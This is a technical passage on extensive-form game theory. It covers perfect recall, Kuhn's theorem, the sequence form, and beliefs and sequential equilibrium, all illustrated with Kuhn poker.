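Let $h$ and $h'$ be two nodes in the same infoset $I$ of player $i$, who has perfect recall. Then $\pi_i(h) = \pi_i(h')$, whatever strategy she uses.

Suppose she uses a behaviour strategy, and write $b(J,a)$ for the probability that she takes action $a$ at infoset $J$. On the way to $h$ she met the infosets $I_1, \dots, I_m$ and took the actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ there. Her own reach is the product of the probabilities of those actions:

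$$\pi_i(h) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} b(I_k, a_k).$$

The right-hand side depends on $h$ only through her experience, the list of her infosets and actions on the way to $h$. Perfect recall makes this list the same at $h'$. The two paths may run through different nodes of $I_1$, but a behaviour strategy uses the same probabilities at every node of an infoset, so each factor is the same. If she has not moved before $I$, both products are empty and equal 1.

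If she uses a mixed strategy instead, her own reach at $h$ is the total probability of the pure strategies that allow $h$. Under Kuhn's definition of perfect recall, exactly the same pure strategies allow $h'$, so the two totals are equal.

Now take player 1 in Kuhn poker when he has checked the queen and faces a bet. In the fixed profile he always checks the queen, but let him check it with any probability $c$. The path to QJ-check-bet runs through QJ, and the path to QK-check-bet runs through QK. He cannot tell these two nodes apart, so he checks with probability $c$ at both. Player 2 bets a third of the time with the jack and always with the king, which gives

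$$\pi(\text{QJ-check-bet}) = c \cdot \left(\tfrac16 \cdot \tfrac13\right) = \tfrac{c}{18}, \qquad \pi(\text{QK-check-bet}) = c \cdot \left(\tfrac16 \cdot 1\right) = \tfrac{c}{6}.$$

Player 1's choice of $c$ scales both probabilities by the same factor. For any positive $c$, he is three times as likely to be facing the king as the jack. If $c = 0$, play never reaches either node, but the counterfactual reaches are still 1/18 and 1/6.

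The next table gives the same breakdown for all three of player 1's later infosets under the fixed profile.

| Player 1's card | Node | Own reach | Counterfactual reach | Reach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | JQ-check-bet | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Jack | JK-check-bet | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/36 |
| Queen | QJ-check-bet | 1 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| Queen | QK-check-bet | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| King | KJ-check-bet | 1/2 | 1/18 | 1/36 |
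| King | KQ-check-bet | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros appear because player 2 never bets the queen after a check. Player 1's own reach depends on his card, so it is the same at every node of an infoset. If he forgot his card after checking, all six nodes would form one infoset, and his own reach would be 5/6, 1 or 1/2 depending on the card. The probability that he held the king would then depend on his own strategy at the opening.

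The lemma covers only the player who is about to act. Player 2's contribution does differ within player 1's infosets, since she could see her card when she bet and he could not see it. At her own infosets, player 1's contribution differs instead. When she holds the queen and faces a bet, her own reach is 1 at both nodes because she has not moved yet. Her counterfactual reach is 1/36 at JQ-bet and 1/12 at KQ-bet, because player 1 bets the king three times as often as the jack.

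### The converse

Conversely, a player has perfect recall if, under every strategy, her own reach is the same at all nodes of each of her infosets. A pure strategy takes each action with probability 0 or 1, so her own reach is 1 at the nodes it allows and 0 at all others. If her own reach is equal throughout each infoset, every pure strategy therefore allows either all of an infoset's nodes or none of them, which is Kuhn's definition of perfect recall.

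A player without perfect recall can still have the same own reach at every node of an information set under a particular strategy. In the left-right game, where the player forgets her first move, suppose she goes left with probability $p$. Her own reach is $p$ at one node of the later information set and $1-p$ at the other, so the two are equal when $p = 1/2$.

Two nodes can have equal own reach under every strategy and still have different experiences, because a forced move with only one option adds an entry to a player's experience but multiplies her own reach by 1. Thompson's *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games* (1952) avoids this by assuming that a player always has at least two alternatives when she moves.

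### Kuhn's theorem

Kuhn's theorem is that, for a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. The two strategies give every leaf the same probability, whatever mixed or behaviour strategy each of the other players uses (Bonanno, *Game Theory*, 2015).

To prove it, fix a mixed strategy $\mu$ and write $\mu[h]$ for the total probability of the pure strategies that allow $h$. Let $z$ be a leaf, and suppose that on the path to $z$ the player moves at the nodes $h_1, \dots, h_m$ and takes the actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$. A pure strategy allows $h_{k+1}$ if and only if it allows $h_k$ and takes $a_k$ there. If $\mu[z]$ is positive, it therefore breaks up into conditional probabilities:

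$$\mu[z] = \prod_{k=1}^{m} \Pr\nolimits_\mu(\text{take } a_k \mid \text{allow } h_k).$$

This formula holds with or without perfect recall. It does not yet describe a behaviour strategy, because each factor depends on the node $h_k$, and a behaviour strategy must use the same probabilities at every node of an infoset. This is the one place where the proof needs perfect recall. Since the same pure strategies allow every node of an infoset $I$, the condition "allow $h_k$" is the same for all of them, and one can write $\mu[I]$ for its probability. The behaviour strategy is then

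$$b(I,a) = \frac{\mu[I,a]}{\mu[I]},$$

where $\mu[I,a]$ is the total probability of the pure strategies that allow $I$ and take $a$ there. Multiplying these fractions along the path to $z$ gives back $\mu[z]$. The contribution of chance and the other players is the same under $\mu$ and $b$, so every such leaf has the same probability under both.

If no pure strategy in the mixture allows $I$, the fraction is 0/0, and $b$ can prescribe anything at $I$ without changing the probability of any leaf. Any path to $I$ passes through a last infoset of hers that the mixture does allow, and the action that leads from it toward $I$ has probability 0 under $\mu$, and hence under $b$. Leaves beyond that action therefore have probability 0 under both $\mu$ and $b$. Sakos (2025), in the lecture notes *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, gives the same argument as an induction on the length of the player's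 action sequence.

It matters that $b$ conditions on the pure strategies that allow the infoset. In Kuhn's three-plan mixed strategy for player 1, one plan, drawn with probability 1/2, bets the king. The other two, with probabilities 1/3 and 1/6, check the king and call if player 2 bets. The plan that bets the king must also include what to do with the king after a check and a bet, although that plan never reaches this situation. Suppose the instruction is to fold. Averaging over all three plans would then give a calling probability of 1/2. Conditioning on the two plans that check the king gives 1, the same as in the fixed profile.

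The opposite direction, turning a behaviour strategy into a mixed one, is easier. The player independently draws an action for each of her infosets in advance, so a pure strategy $s$ has probability $\prod_I b(I, s(I))$. When we add the probabilities of the pure strategies that allow a leaf, each infoset off the path contributes a factor of 1, leaving the product of the probabilities of her actions on the path. Thompson credits this result to Dalkey. It doesn't require perfect recall, only that no path passes through the same infoset twice. An absentminded player who continues with probability 1/2 at each visit will continue once and then stop a quarter of the time. No pure strategy can produce this outcome, so no mixed strategy can either. This is why Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013), in *Game Theory*, warn that some behaviour strategies have no mixed equivalent.

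Later authors have extended the theorem beyond finite trees. Heymann and colleagues prove it for games in product form, which describe what each player knows without fixing an order of moves in a tree. Their proof allows continuous sets of actions. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) covers games in which players may not know that some moves exist. Such a game consists of several trees, and perfect recall has to hold for information sets across all of them.

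### A mixture that no behaviour strategy can copy

The left-right game shows what can happen when the lemma does not apply. If the player tosses a coin to choose between her two winning plans, the leaves left-up and right-down each have probability 1/2, and the leaves left-down and right-up have probability 0.

Suppose a behaviour strategy goes left with probability $p$ and up with probability $q$. To match the mixture, it must give left-down probability 0, so $p(1-q) = 0$, which means $p = 0$ or $q = 1$. If $p = 0$, play never ends at left-up, and if $q = 1$, it never ends at right-down, so no behaviour strategy matches the mixture. Bonanno's textbook uses this argument to show that the theorem fails without perfect recall.

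The construction in the proof of Kuhn's theorem fails here because its conditional probabilities differ between two nodes of the same information set. In this mixture, the only pure strategy that can reach the node after left plays up, and the only one that can reach the node after right plays down. The construction therefore requires up with probability 1 at the first node and 0 at the second, but a behavioral strategy must use the same probability at both.

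Thompson showed that something similar happens whenever perfect recall fails. Suppose the player is not absentminded, but one of her infosets contains nodes $x$ and $y$, and some pure strategy $s$ allows $x$ but rules out $y$. Pick a pure strategy $s'$ that allows $y$, and let $s$ and $s'$ take different actions, $a$ and $a'$, at the infoset. Let her toss a fair coin to choose between $s$ and $s'$. If the other players and chance give positive probability to the moves leading to $x$ and $y$, play sometimes reaches $x$ and continues with $a$, and sometimes reaches $y$ and continues with $a'$. It never reaches $y$ and continues with $a$, because $s$ rules out $y$ and $s'$ doesn't take $a$. A behaviour strategy with the same results would have to reach $y$ with positive probability and take $a$ at the infoset with positive probability, but because its draws are independent, it would sometimes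 reach $y$ and then take $a$.

Perfect recall is thus both necessary and sufficient for Kuhn's theorem. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, credit Kuhn's 1953 paper with both results. But Thompson, in a RAND Corporation memorandum of January 1952, credits Kuhn with sufficiency and proves necessity himself. In a game with imperfect recall but no absentmindedness, behaviour strategies can still reproduce some mixed strategies, but not all.

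Without the missing strategies, a player can be limited to a much lower guaranteed payoff. Add an opponent to the left-right game who, without seeing any moves, names either "left-up" or "right-down". The player earns 1 if play ends at the one he did not name, and 0 otherwise. With the coin-toss mixture she earns 1/2 on average whichever he names. With a behaviour strategy she earns $(1-p)(1-q)$ if he names left-up and $pq$ if he names right-down. The product of these payoffs is $p(1-p) \cdot q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/16, so the smaller payoff is at most 1/4. She can guarantee 1/4 by randomising evenly at both infosets. Carminati and colleagues interpret a mixed strategy as teammates who coordinate before the game, and a behaviour strategy as teammates who each randomise on their own.

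Imperfect recall doesn't always put a player at a disadvantage. Thompson calls a game structure solvable by behaviour strategies if, for all possible payoffs, every coalition of players can guarantee itself as much with behaviour strategies as with mixed ones. Perfect recall is sufficient for this but not necessary. He proves that a structure is solvable exactly when it is equivalent, in terms of what coalitions can guarantee, to some structure with perfect recall.

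### The sequence form

With perfect recall, one number per information set is enough to record a player's own reach. The sequence form, a way of writing strategies, uses this to turn the search for an equilibrium into a problem with linear constraints.

Another way to write a strategy is as a list of behaviour probabilities, but these multiply along a path. If player 1 checks the queen with probability $c$ and calls a later bet with probability $d$, any leaf where he has done both has a reach probability proportional to $cd$. Such products are not convex in the player's own strategy, as Kroer (2022) points out in *Extensive-Form Games*, and standard optimisation methods need convexity. For example, $cd$ is 0 at $(c,d) = (1,0)$ and at $(0,1)$, but 1/4 halfway between them. Mixing over pure strategies avoids the products, because the payoff is linear in the mixture's weights, but there are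 too many pure strategies.

The sequence form uses a separate variable for each product of a player's own action probabilities. A sequence is a list of the player's own actions from the root to some point in the game. With perfect recall, all the nodes of an infoset $I$ have the same sequence, which von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, writes as $\sigma_I$. The last action and the infoset where the player took it therefore identify every sequence except the empty one, so the number of sequences is 1 plus the total number of actions at her infosets. In Kuhn poker, each player has six infosets with two actions each, which gives 13 sequences, compared with 64 pure strategies.

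The variable $x(\sigma)$ is the probability that the player makes all the moves in $\sigma$ if given the chance, in other words her own reach after those moves. The variables must be nonnegative and satisfy

$$x(\varnothing) = 1, \qquad \sum_{a \in A(I)} x(\sigma_I a) = x(\sigma_I) \quad \text{for every infoset } I.$$

The right-hand side of the second equation is the lemma at work. It is the player's own reach at $I$, and only because this is the same at every node can a single number stand there. For player 1 with the queen, the two equations are

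$$x(\text{check}) + x(\text{bet}) = 1, \qquad x(\text{check, fold}) + x(\text{check, call}) = x(\text{check}).$$

The fixed profile gives player 1 the values below, with $x(\varnothing) = 1$ as the thirteenth.

| Card | Check | Bet | Check, then fold | Check, then call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Queen | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| King | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In each row the first two entries add up to 1, and the last two add up to the first entry. With 13 variables and seven equations, player 1 has six free numbers, the same as in a behaviour strategy. Player 2 never moves twice in a hand, so the empty sequence precedes all six of her infosets and her two variables at each one add up to 1.

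Von Stengel calls a list of values $x$ a realization plan. A list is the plan of some mixed strategy if and only if it satisfies the linear constraints, and two mixed strategies are equivalent if and only if they have the same plan. Dividing $x(\sigma_I a)$ by $x(\sigma_I)$ recovers the behaviour strategy at $I$, which can be chosen freely where $x(\sigma_I) = 0$. He obtains Kuhn's theorem as a corollary by converting a mixed strategy to its plan and the plan to a behaviour strategy.

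The map from mixed strategies to plans is linear. In Kuhn poker it takes a 63-dimensional set of mixed strategies onto a six-dimensional set of plans, which is why so many different mixtures amount to the same play. The corners of the set of plans are the pure strategies, with those that always lead to the same play counted once. Player 1 has 27 of them, the number Kuhn counted. Player 2 has all 64, because none of her moves makes another of her information sets irrelevant.

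Payoffs are also linear in each player's variables. If $y$ is player 2's realization plan, player 1's expected payoff is $x^\top A y$. The matrix $A$ has a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's, and its entries are leaf payoffs multiplied by the probabilities of the chance moves leading there. For example, player 1 wins two chips when he calls with the queen after player 2 bets the jack. This deal has probability 1/6, so the entry is 1/3. Multiplying it by the sequences' realization probabilities, 1/2 for his and 1/3 for hers, gives the leaf's contribution of 1/18. The matrix is 13 by 13 with only 30 nonzero entries, one for each leaf, while a table of all pairs of pure strategies has 4,096 entries. Chance and the opponent affect only the payoffs, so the constraints on a player's plan involve only that player's own reach, both in von Stengel's survey and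 in recent work such as *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026).

The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are the solutions of a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. Player 2 wants a plan $y$ that minimises player 1's best possible payoff. For a fixed $y$, finding that payoff is a linear program in player 1's plan $x$. Linear programming duality replaces it with an equivalent minimisation over variables $u$, one for each of player 1's infosets plus one for the empty sequence. Player 2 can then minimise over $u$ and $y$ together. In Kuhn poker this program has 7 + 13 = 20 variables, and its minimum is −1/18.

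With 13 ranks in the deck instead of three, each player in Kuhn poker would have 26 infosets and about 67 million pure strategies, but only 53 sequences. In general, the size of the linear program grows in proportion to the size of the game tree, while the number of pure strategies can grow exponentially.

Several people found the idea independently. I. V. Romanovskii published the zero-sum result in the Soviet Union in 1962, but by von Stengel's account it was long overlooked in the English-speaking world. Selten used the same linear strategy spaces in 1988, though not for computation. In 1992, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo gave a polynomial-time algorithm that used sequences for one player and pure strategies for the other. Von Stengel's 1996 version used sequences for both. That year, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel extended the method to two-player games that are not zero-sum, where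 the problem is no longer a linear program but still has the same size as the tree.

*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) builds on these constraints to compute a refined kind of equilibrium, in which players may make small mistakes but make worse ones much more rarely. This restricts the behaviour probabilities at each infoset to a region with $m!$ corners, where $m$ is the number of actions. Multiplying the restriction by the player's own reach at the infoset makes it linear in the sequence variables, and $m^2$ extra variables per infoset replace the list of corners. The multiplication works only because the player's own reach is the same at every node of the infoset.

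## Beliefs about which node has been reached

A player at an infoset who knows everyone's strategies can calculate her belief about which of its nodes play has reached.

### The belief formula

Let $\mu(h \mid I)$ be the probability that play is at node $h$, given that it has reached infoset $I$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\mu(h \mid I) = \frac{\Pr(I \mid h)\,\pi(h)}{\Pr(I)}.$$

Since $h$ belongs to $I$, play that reaches $h$ has certainly reached $I$, and the first factor is 1. With perfect recall, no play passes through $I$ twice, so the probability of reaching $I$ is the sum of the reach probabilities of its nodes. (For an absentminded player this step fails.) This gives

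$$\mu(h \mid I) = \frac{\pi(h)}{\sum_{h' \in I} \pi(h')} = \frac{\pi_i(h)\,\pi_{-i}(h)}{\sum_{h' \in I} \pi_i(h')\,\pi_{-i}(h')}.$$

Perfect recall also makes the player's own reach the same at every node of $I$, so as long as it is positive it cancels:

$$\mu(h \mid I) = \frac{\pi_{-i}(h)}{\sum_{h' \in I} \pi_{-i}(h')}.$$

The belief in a node is its counterfactual reach divided by the total counterfactual reach of the infoset. The player's own reach probability cancels because, under perfect recall, it is the same at every node in the infoset. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018) write out this cancellation line by line in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, while deriving a result about learning algorithms.

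It follows that a player's belief does not depend on her own earlier strategy. In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, Milchtaich (2026) writes this as an equation in which any two of the player's strategies that reach the infoset with positive probability give the same conditional probabilities over its nodes. The player can therefore reconsider her whole plan without revising her beliefs at any infoset. Her opponents' beliefs do depend on her strategy, and bluffing relies on this.

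### Beliefs in Kuhn poker

When player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, her counterfactual reach is 1/36 at JQ-bet and 1/12 at KQ-bet. Dividing each by their sum, 1/9, gives her beliefs that player 1 has the jack with probability 1/4 and the king with probability 3/4.

Player 1 has the same belief when he has checked the queen and faces a bet. His counterfactual reach is 1/18 at QJ-check-bet and 1/6 at QK-check-bet, and dividing each by their total, 2/9, gives 1/4 and 3/4 again. Updating after each move gives the same result. After the deal, he thinks the jack and the king equally likely. His own check doesn't change this, because he would have checked in either case. Player 2 bets a third of the time with the jack and always with the king, so her bet moves the odds of jack to king from 1:1 to 1:3.

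The two beliefs agree because both players face the same decision. Calling with the queen risks one chip to gain three, so a player is willing to randomise between calling and folding only if the other is three times as likely to hold the king as the jack. In equilibrium, each player must therefore bet the king three times as often as the jack.

The table gives the beliefs at all twelve infosets under the fixed profile. Each entry shows the probabilities of the opponent's possible cards.

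| Player's own card | Player 1, opening | Player 1, after check and bet | Player 2, after a check | Player 2, after a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Q 1/2, K 1/2 | K 1 | Q 2/3, K 1/3 | K 1 |
| Queen | J 1/2, K 1/2 | J 1/4, K 3/4 | J 5/8, K 3/8 | J 1/4, K 3/4 |
| King | J 1/2, Q 1/2 | J 1 | J 5/11, Q 6/11 | J 1 |

Player 1 checks the jack more often than the king, so after a check, too, player 2 with the queen thinks the jack more likely than she did after the deal. Four entries are certainties because neither player bets the queen under this profile. A player who holds the jack or king and sees a bet therefore knows that the opponent holds the other.

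### Infosets that play never reaches

Unlike the fixed profile, many equilibria leave some infosets unreached. If $\pi(h)$ is zero at every node of an infoset, the original formula gives 0/0, and how to handle this depends on whose choices make those probabilities zero.

Suppose only the player's own choices keep play away from the infoset. At one end of Kuhn's family of optimal strategies, player 1 always bets the king, so he never faces a bet after checking it. His own reach is 0 at both KJ-check-bet and KQ-check-bet, but his counterfactual reach is 1/18 at the first and 0 at the second. The cancelled formula therefore gives probability 1 to player 2 having the jack. This is the right belief if he checks the king by mistake, since he would hold the same belief if he checked it with any positive probability. Milchtaich calls the requirement that beliefs follow this rule augmented weak consistency.

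If the other players' choices or chance rule out the infoset, its counterfactual reach is also zero and the cancelled formula gives 0/0. At the other end of Kuhn's family of equilibria, player 1 never bets at the opening, so player 2 never faces a bet, and Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what she would believe if she did.

Her plan for that situation still matters because it stops player 1 from betting. Suppose she calls with the queen with probability $\eta$, folds the jack and calls with the king. If player 1 has the jack, betting gives him an average of $(-1-3\eta)/2$ and checking gives him −1, so he gains by betting unless $\eta \ge 1/3$. If he has the king, betting gives him an average of $(2+\eta)/2$ and checking gives him 7/6, so he gains by betting unless $\eta \le 1/3$. To keep him from betting either card, she must therefore call with the queen with probability exactly 1/3.

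The player is willing to randomise only if she thinks the king is three times as likely as the jack. In the equilibrium, she must therefore assign probability 3/4 to the king and 1/4 to the jack at an information set where Bayes' rule doesn't determine her beliefs.

### Assessments and sequential equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, dealt with such cases by making beliefs part of the solution. Their solution is an assessment $(\sigma, \mu)$, which consists of a strategy profile and a belief at every information set. An assessment is a sequential equilibrium if it meets two conditions.

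- **Sequential rationality.** At every infoset, including those that play never reaches, the player's strategy is optimal for the rest of the game, given her belief there and the other players' strategies.
- **Consistency.** There is a sequence of profiles $\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \dots$ that converges to $\sigma$, in which every player takes every action with positive probability, and the beliefs $\mu^1, \mu^2, \dots$ that Bayes' rule gives for these profiles converge to $\mu$.

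Since the profiles in the sequence are fully random, play reaches every infoset with positive probability and 0/0 never arises. The small probabilities can be thought of as trembles, or slips of the hand, an idea that Kreps and Wilson took from Selten's work on perfect equilibrium. Where the earlier formulas apply, consistency gives the same beliefs. If the profile $\sigma$ reaches an infoset, the limit is the ordinary Bayesian belief. If only the player's own choices exclude it, her own reach probability cancels at every step of the sequence, and the limit is the belief given by the formula without it.

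Kreps and Wilson proved that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one sequential equilibrium, and that the strategies of any sequential equilibrium form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in every self-contained part of the game. This excludes empty threats, which a Nash equilibrium can contain because a player never has to carry them out. Kreps and Wilson also showed that the strategies of a sequential equilibrium can be defined without mentioning beliefs. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) restates this definition, which requires a sequence of fully random profiles converging to $\sigma$ in which each player's strategy is nearly a best response once play has reached any of her infosets, with an error that shrinks to zero.

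In the equilibrium where player 1 never bets, let him bet the jack with a small probability $\varepsilon_J$ and the king with a small probability $\varepsilon_K$. Player 2 with the queen then believes that a bet comes from the jack with probability

$$\frac{\varepsilon_J}{\varepsilon_J + \varepsilon_K}.$$

This tends to 1/4 if and only if $\varepsilon_K/\varepsilon_J$ tends to 3, so in the limit player 1 must slip three times as often with the king as with the jack. If he were equally likely to slip with either card, player 2 would assign probability 1/2 to each. Calling with the queen would then be worth 0 to her against −1 for folding, so she would always call, and he would do better to bet the king, earning 3/2 instead of 7/6. If he slipped only with the king, she would always fold the queen, and he would do better to bluff with the jack. The trembles with the queen can have any size,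 because player 2 should fold the jack and call with the king whatever she believes.

With the three-to-one ratio, the equilibrium passes Kreps and Wilson's test. Any other limiting ratio fails it.

Consistency also links beliefs at different infosets. Player 2 has three infosets after a bet, one for each card she can hold, and the same three trembles determine her beliefs at all of them. Her beliefs depend on the ratio of $\varepsilon_J$ to $\varepsilon_K$ when she holds the queen, $\varepsilon_Q$ to $\varepsilon_K$ when she holds the jack, and $\varepsilon_J$ to $\varepsilon_Q$ when she holds the king. Suppose she thinks the jack is a third as likely as the king when she holds the queen, and the queen is as likely as the king when she holds the jack. Then when she holds the king, she must think the jack is a third as likely as the queen. Any other belief with the king could still satisfy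 Bayes' rule at each infoset separately, but no sequence of trembles would produce all three beliefs together.

### Checking for consistency

The definition requires a sequence but gives no method for finding one. A common technique is to assign each action a monomial, such as $\varepsilon$, $3\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^2$, and let $\varepsilon$ go to zero. In the example, assigning $\varepsilon$ to a bet with the jack, $3\varepsilon$ to a bet with the king and $\varepsilon^2$ to a bet with the queen produces the required beliefs. Streufert (2007) showed in *Characterizing Consistency with Monomials* that such monomials exist for every consistent assessment, and in doing so repaired an error in Kreps and Wilson's proofs.

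In *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (2024), Graf, Engesser and Nebel turn the definition of sequential equilibrium into a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities. For consistency they use a result of Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny, which replaces the infinite sequence with finitely many equations in the action probabilities and beliefs. For sequential rationality they use the one-shot deviation principle. If an assessment is consistent, it is enough to check that no player can gain by changing her behaviour at a single information set.

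Without consistency this shortcut fails. Graf and colleagues give an assessment in which a player's beliefs at an earlier and a later infoset conflict. Under her later belief, switching her later action would lower her payoff from 2 to 0, but under her earlier belief, the same switch would raise it from 1 to 2. No change at a single infoset looks profitable when she gets there, yet she would like to commit to a different plan beforehand. Their program computes all the sequential equilibria of a game in symbolic form, even when the payoffs contain unknown parameters, and they believe it is the first to do this for general finite games.

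### Objections to trembles

Many game theorists have been uneasy about consistency, including Kreps and Wilson, who introduced it. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) quotes them asking how a consistent assessment ought to be defined, and cites Kreps's later remark that a lot of bodies are buried in the definition.

One complaint is that the trembles have no independent rationale. In the equilibrium where player 1 never bets, nothing he does explains why his slips should favour the king by three to one. The ratio is chosen to support the equilibrium. Milchtaich argues more generally that people can sustain a convention about how to play by following it, but that it is hard to see how they would come to share a belief at an infoset that is never reached, since play never tests that belief.

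One reply in this example is that the ratio comes from the other equilibria in Kuhn's family. In all of them, player 1 bets the jack a third as often as the king, so after a bet player 2 assigns probability 1/4 to the jack and 3/4 to the king. The equilibrium without bets is the limit of these equilibria. Player 2 can also defend her choice without any belief, because calling a third of the time is part of the only strategy that guarantees her 1/18 of a chip per hand. Neither reply carries over to games in general.

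Another reply reinterprets the trembles. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) assume that players rank their hypotheses about one another. A player uses her main hypothesis until something happens that it rules out, then turns to the next one. She doesn't have to believe that anyone plays by mistake, but player 2's secondary hypothesis would still have to be that player 1 bets kings three times as often as jacks. Blume and colleagues note that Kreps and Wilson themselves proposed a similar procedure for forming beliefs.

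Milchtaich asks which sets of deviations are just sufficient to explain how play reached an infoset, and does not assume that players share one particular belief. After an unexpected bet, player 2 with the queen has two such explanations, that player 1 bets the jack and that he bets the king. The first makes her certain of the jack, so she should call, and the second makes her certain of the king, so she should fold. In an agnostic sequential equilibrium, each player's choice must be optimal under every such belief, so the equilibrium where player 1 never bets fails the test. The fixed profile passes because play reaches every infoset and no such explanations are needed.

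Milchtaich proves that a strategy profile is agnostic exactly when it forms a sequential equilibrium with every consistent system of beliefs, whereas Kreps and Wilson require only one. Some games have no agnostic equilibrium. Suppose player 1 can leave the game, choose left or choose right, and leaving is always best for him. If he stays, player 2 wants to match his choice but cannot see it. Neither of her actions is best against both left and right, so the game has no agnostic equilibrium. For such games, Milchtaich proposes leaving player 2's action unspecified, since the outcome is clear without it.

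Trembles also need not depend on payoffs. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), players choose between a risky option and a safe one, and see each other's choices but not results. In one sequential equilibrium, when a player returns to the safe option after an experiment, the other is certain that the experiment succeeded. But returning after a success is strictly dominated, meaning that another choice is better whatever the others do. Consistency allows this belief because a player can tremble towards a bad action as easily as a good one. The paper therefore considers only what it calls reasonable beliefs, and proves that exactly one system of them fits each strategy profile.

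### Kreps and Ramey's counterexample

Kreps and Wilson claimed that consistent beliefs are always structurally consistent, meaning that at each information set a player could explain her belief by a single alternative hypothesis about the strategies the others have used. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed by example that this is false. They also found that even when a single hypothesis explains the belief, it can contradict sequential rationality's assumption that everyone will follow the original strategies from then on.

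In Milchtaich's example, chance decides whether three players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, and none of them learns the order. Players 1 and 3 can each quit or proceed, and in every equilibrium both quit, so player 2 never moves. Her strategy in these equilibria makes sense only if she gives some weight to both of her nodes, the one reached when player 1 proceeds and the one reached when player 3 does. Under any single hypothesis that gives weight to both nodes, players 1 and 3 each proceed with positive probability. This conflicts with the equilibrium, in which she is supposed to expect whichever of them moves after her to quit for certain.

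Her belief is easier to explain if she considers that either player 1 or player 3 may have deviated, but not both. Kreps and Ramey show that combining hypotheses in this way removes the difficulty in general. They add that it makes the opponents' deviations correlated, and ask why one should accept this kind of correlation but not others.

Consistency does exclude some. In one of Milchtaich's examples, players 1 to 4 each choose left or right, everyone is supposed to choose right, and player 5 learns only that exactly two of them chose left. She might suspect that either players 1 and 2 or players 3 and 4 had coordinated, and give each pair probability 1/2. Consistency rules this out. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that players $i$ and $j$ chose left. Since players tremble independently, every consistent belief satisfies

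$$p_{12}\,p_{34} = p_{13}\,p_{24} = p_{14}\,p_{23},$$

while her suspicion makes the first product 1/4 and the other two 0.

Milchtaich also sharpens Kreps and Ramey's result. Beliefs that come from minimal explanations are always structurally consistent and never contradict how players are expected to behave later, and every consistent belief is a weighted average of them. In a sequential equilibrium, players' beliefs are therefore a mixture of simple explanations for the unexpected play, with few restrictions on the weights.

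### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Economists often use a weaker concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which keeps sequential rationality but replaces the limit of trembles with more direct conditions on beliefs. It has several versions. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole precisely defined one for a restricted class of games in 1991, and Bonanno defined one for all finite games in 2011, using a theory of how people revise their beliefs.

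Bonanno's version ranks all nodes by plausibility. An action with positive probability leads to a node as plausible as the one before it, and an action with probability zero leads to a less plausible one. At each infoset, a player gives positive probability to exactly the most plausible nodes, and she uses Bayes' rule at infosets that play reaches. This determines which nodes she considers possible at an unreached infoset but leaves much about their probabilities undetermined. In the Kuhn equilibrium without bets, player 2 can rank all her nodes after a bet as equally plausible and then choose their probabilities separately for each card she might hold. She can choose 1/4 and 3/4 with the queen and 1/2 each with either of the other cards, which violates Kreps and Wilson's consistency.

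A ranking is easier to check than a limit, and Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) use this in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* to build an algorithm for two-player games. It adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts strategies towards actions that would have done better. After each round the algorithm also updates the beliefs, using Bayes' rule at infosets that play reaches and a uniform distribution over the most plausible nodes elsewhere. They tested it on about 2,000 games derived from a card game in which players bid for prizes, with payoffs of around 10. After 500 rounds, the most that a player could gain by changing one action at any infoset was about 0.01 on average. After 5,000 rounds it was 0.007 in the smaller games and 0.010 in the larger ones. The algorithm was usually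 slower than standard counterfactual regret minimisation, but its running time was of the same order of magnitude.

The uniform rule is convenient, but it can discard information that the cancelled formula would keep. Suppose player 1 always bets the queen, and player 2 bets as in the fixed profile if player 1 checks. Only player 1's own choices prevent play from reaching his infoset after he checks the queen and faces a bet, and the correct belief there is 1/4 and 3/4. If the ranking treats both nodes as equally plausible, the uniform rule gives 1/2 and 1/2, and he would always call. A uniform belief also would not support the equilibrium in which player 1 never bets.

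### When an infoset is too large to list

A belief has two entries in Kuhn poker, while in Texas hold'em a player can hold any of 1,326 hands. In Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, information sets often contain a million positions and can contain a billion. *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) shows that even the simplest version of computing a belief, finding the histories that fit what a player has observed, is probably intractable in general. Programs for large games therefore approximate beliefs, and they differ in how much they use the opponent's strategy.

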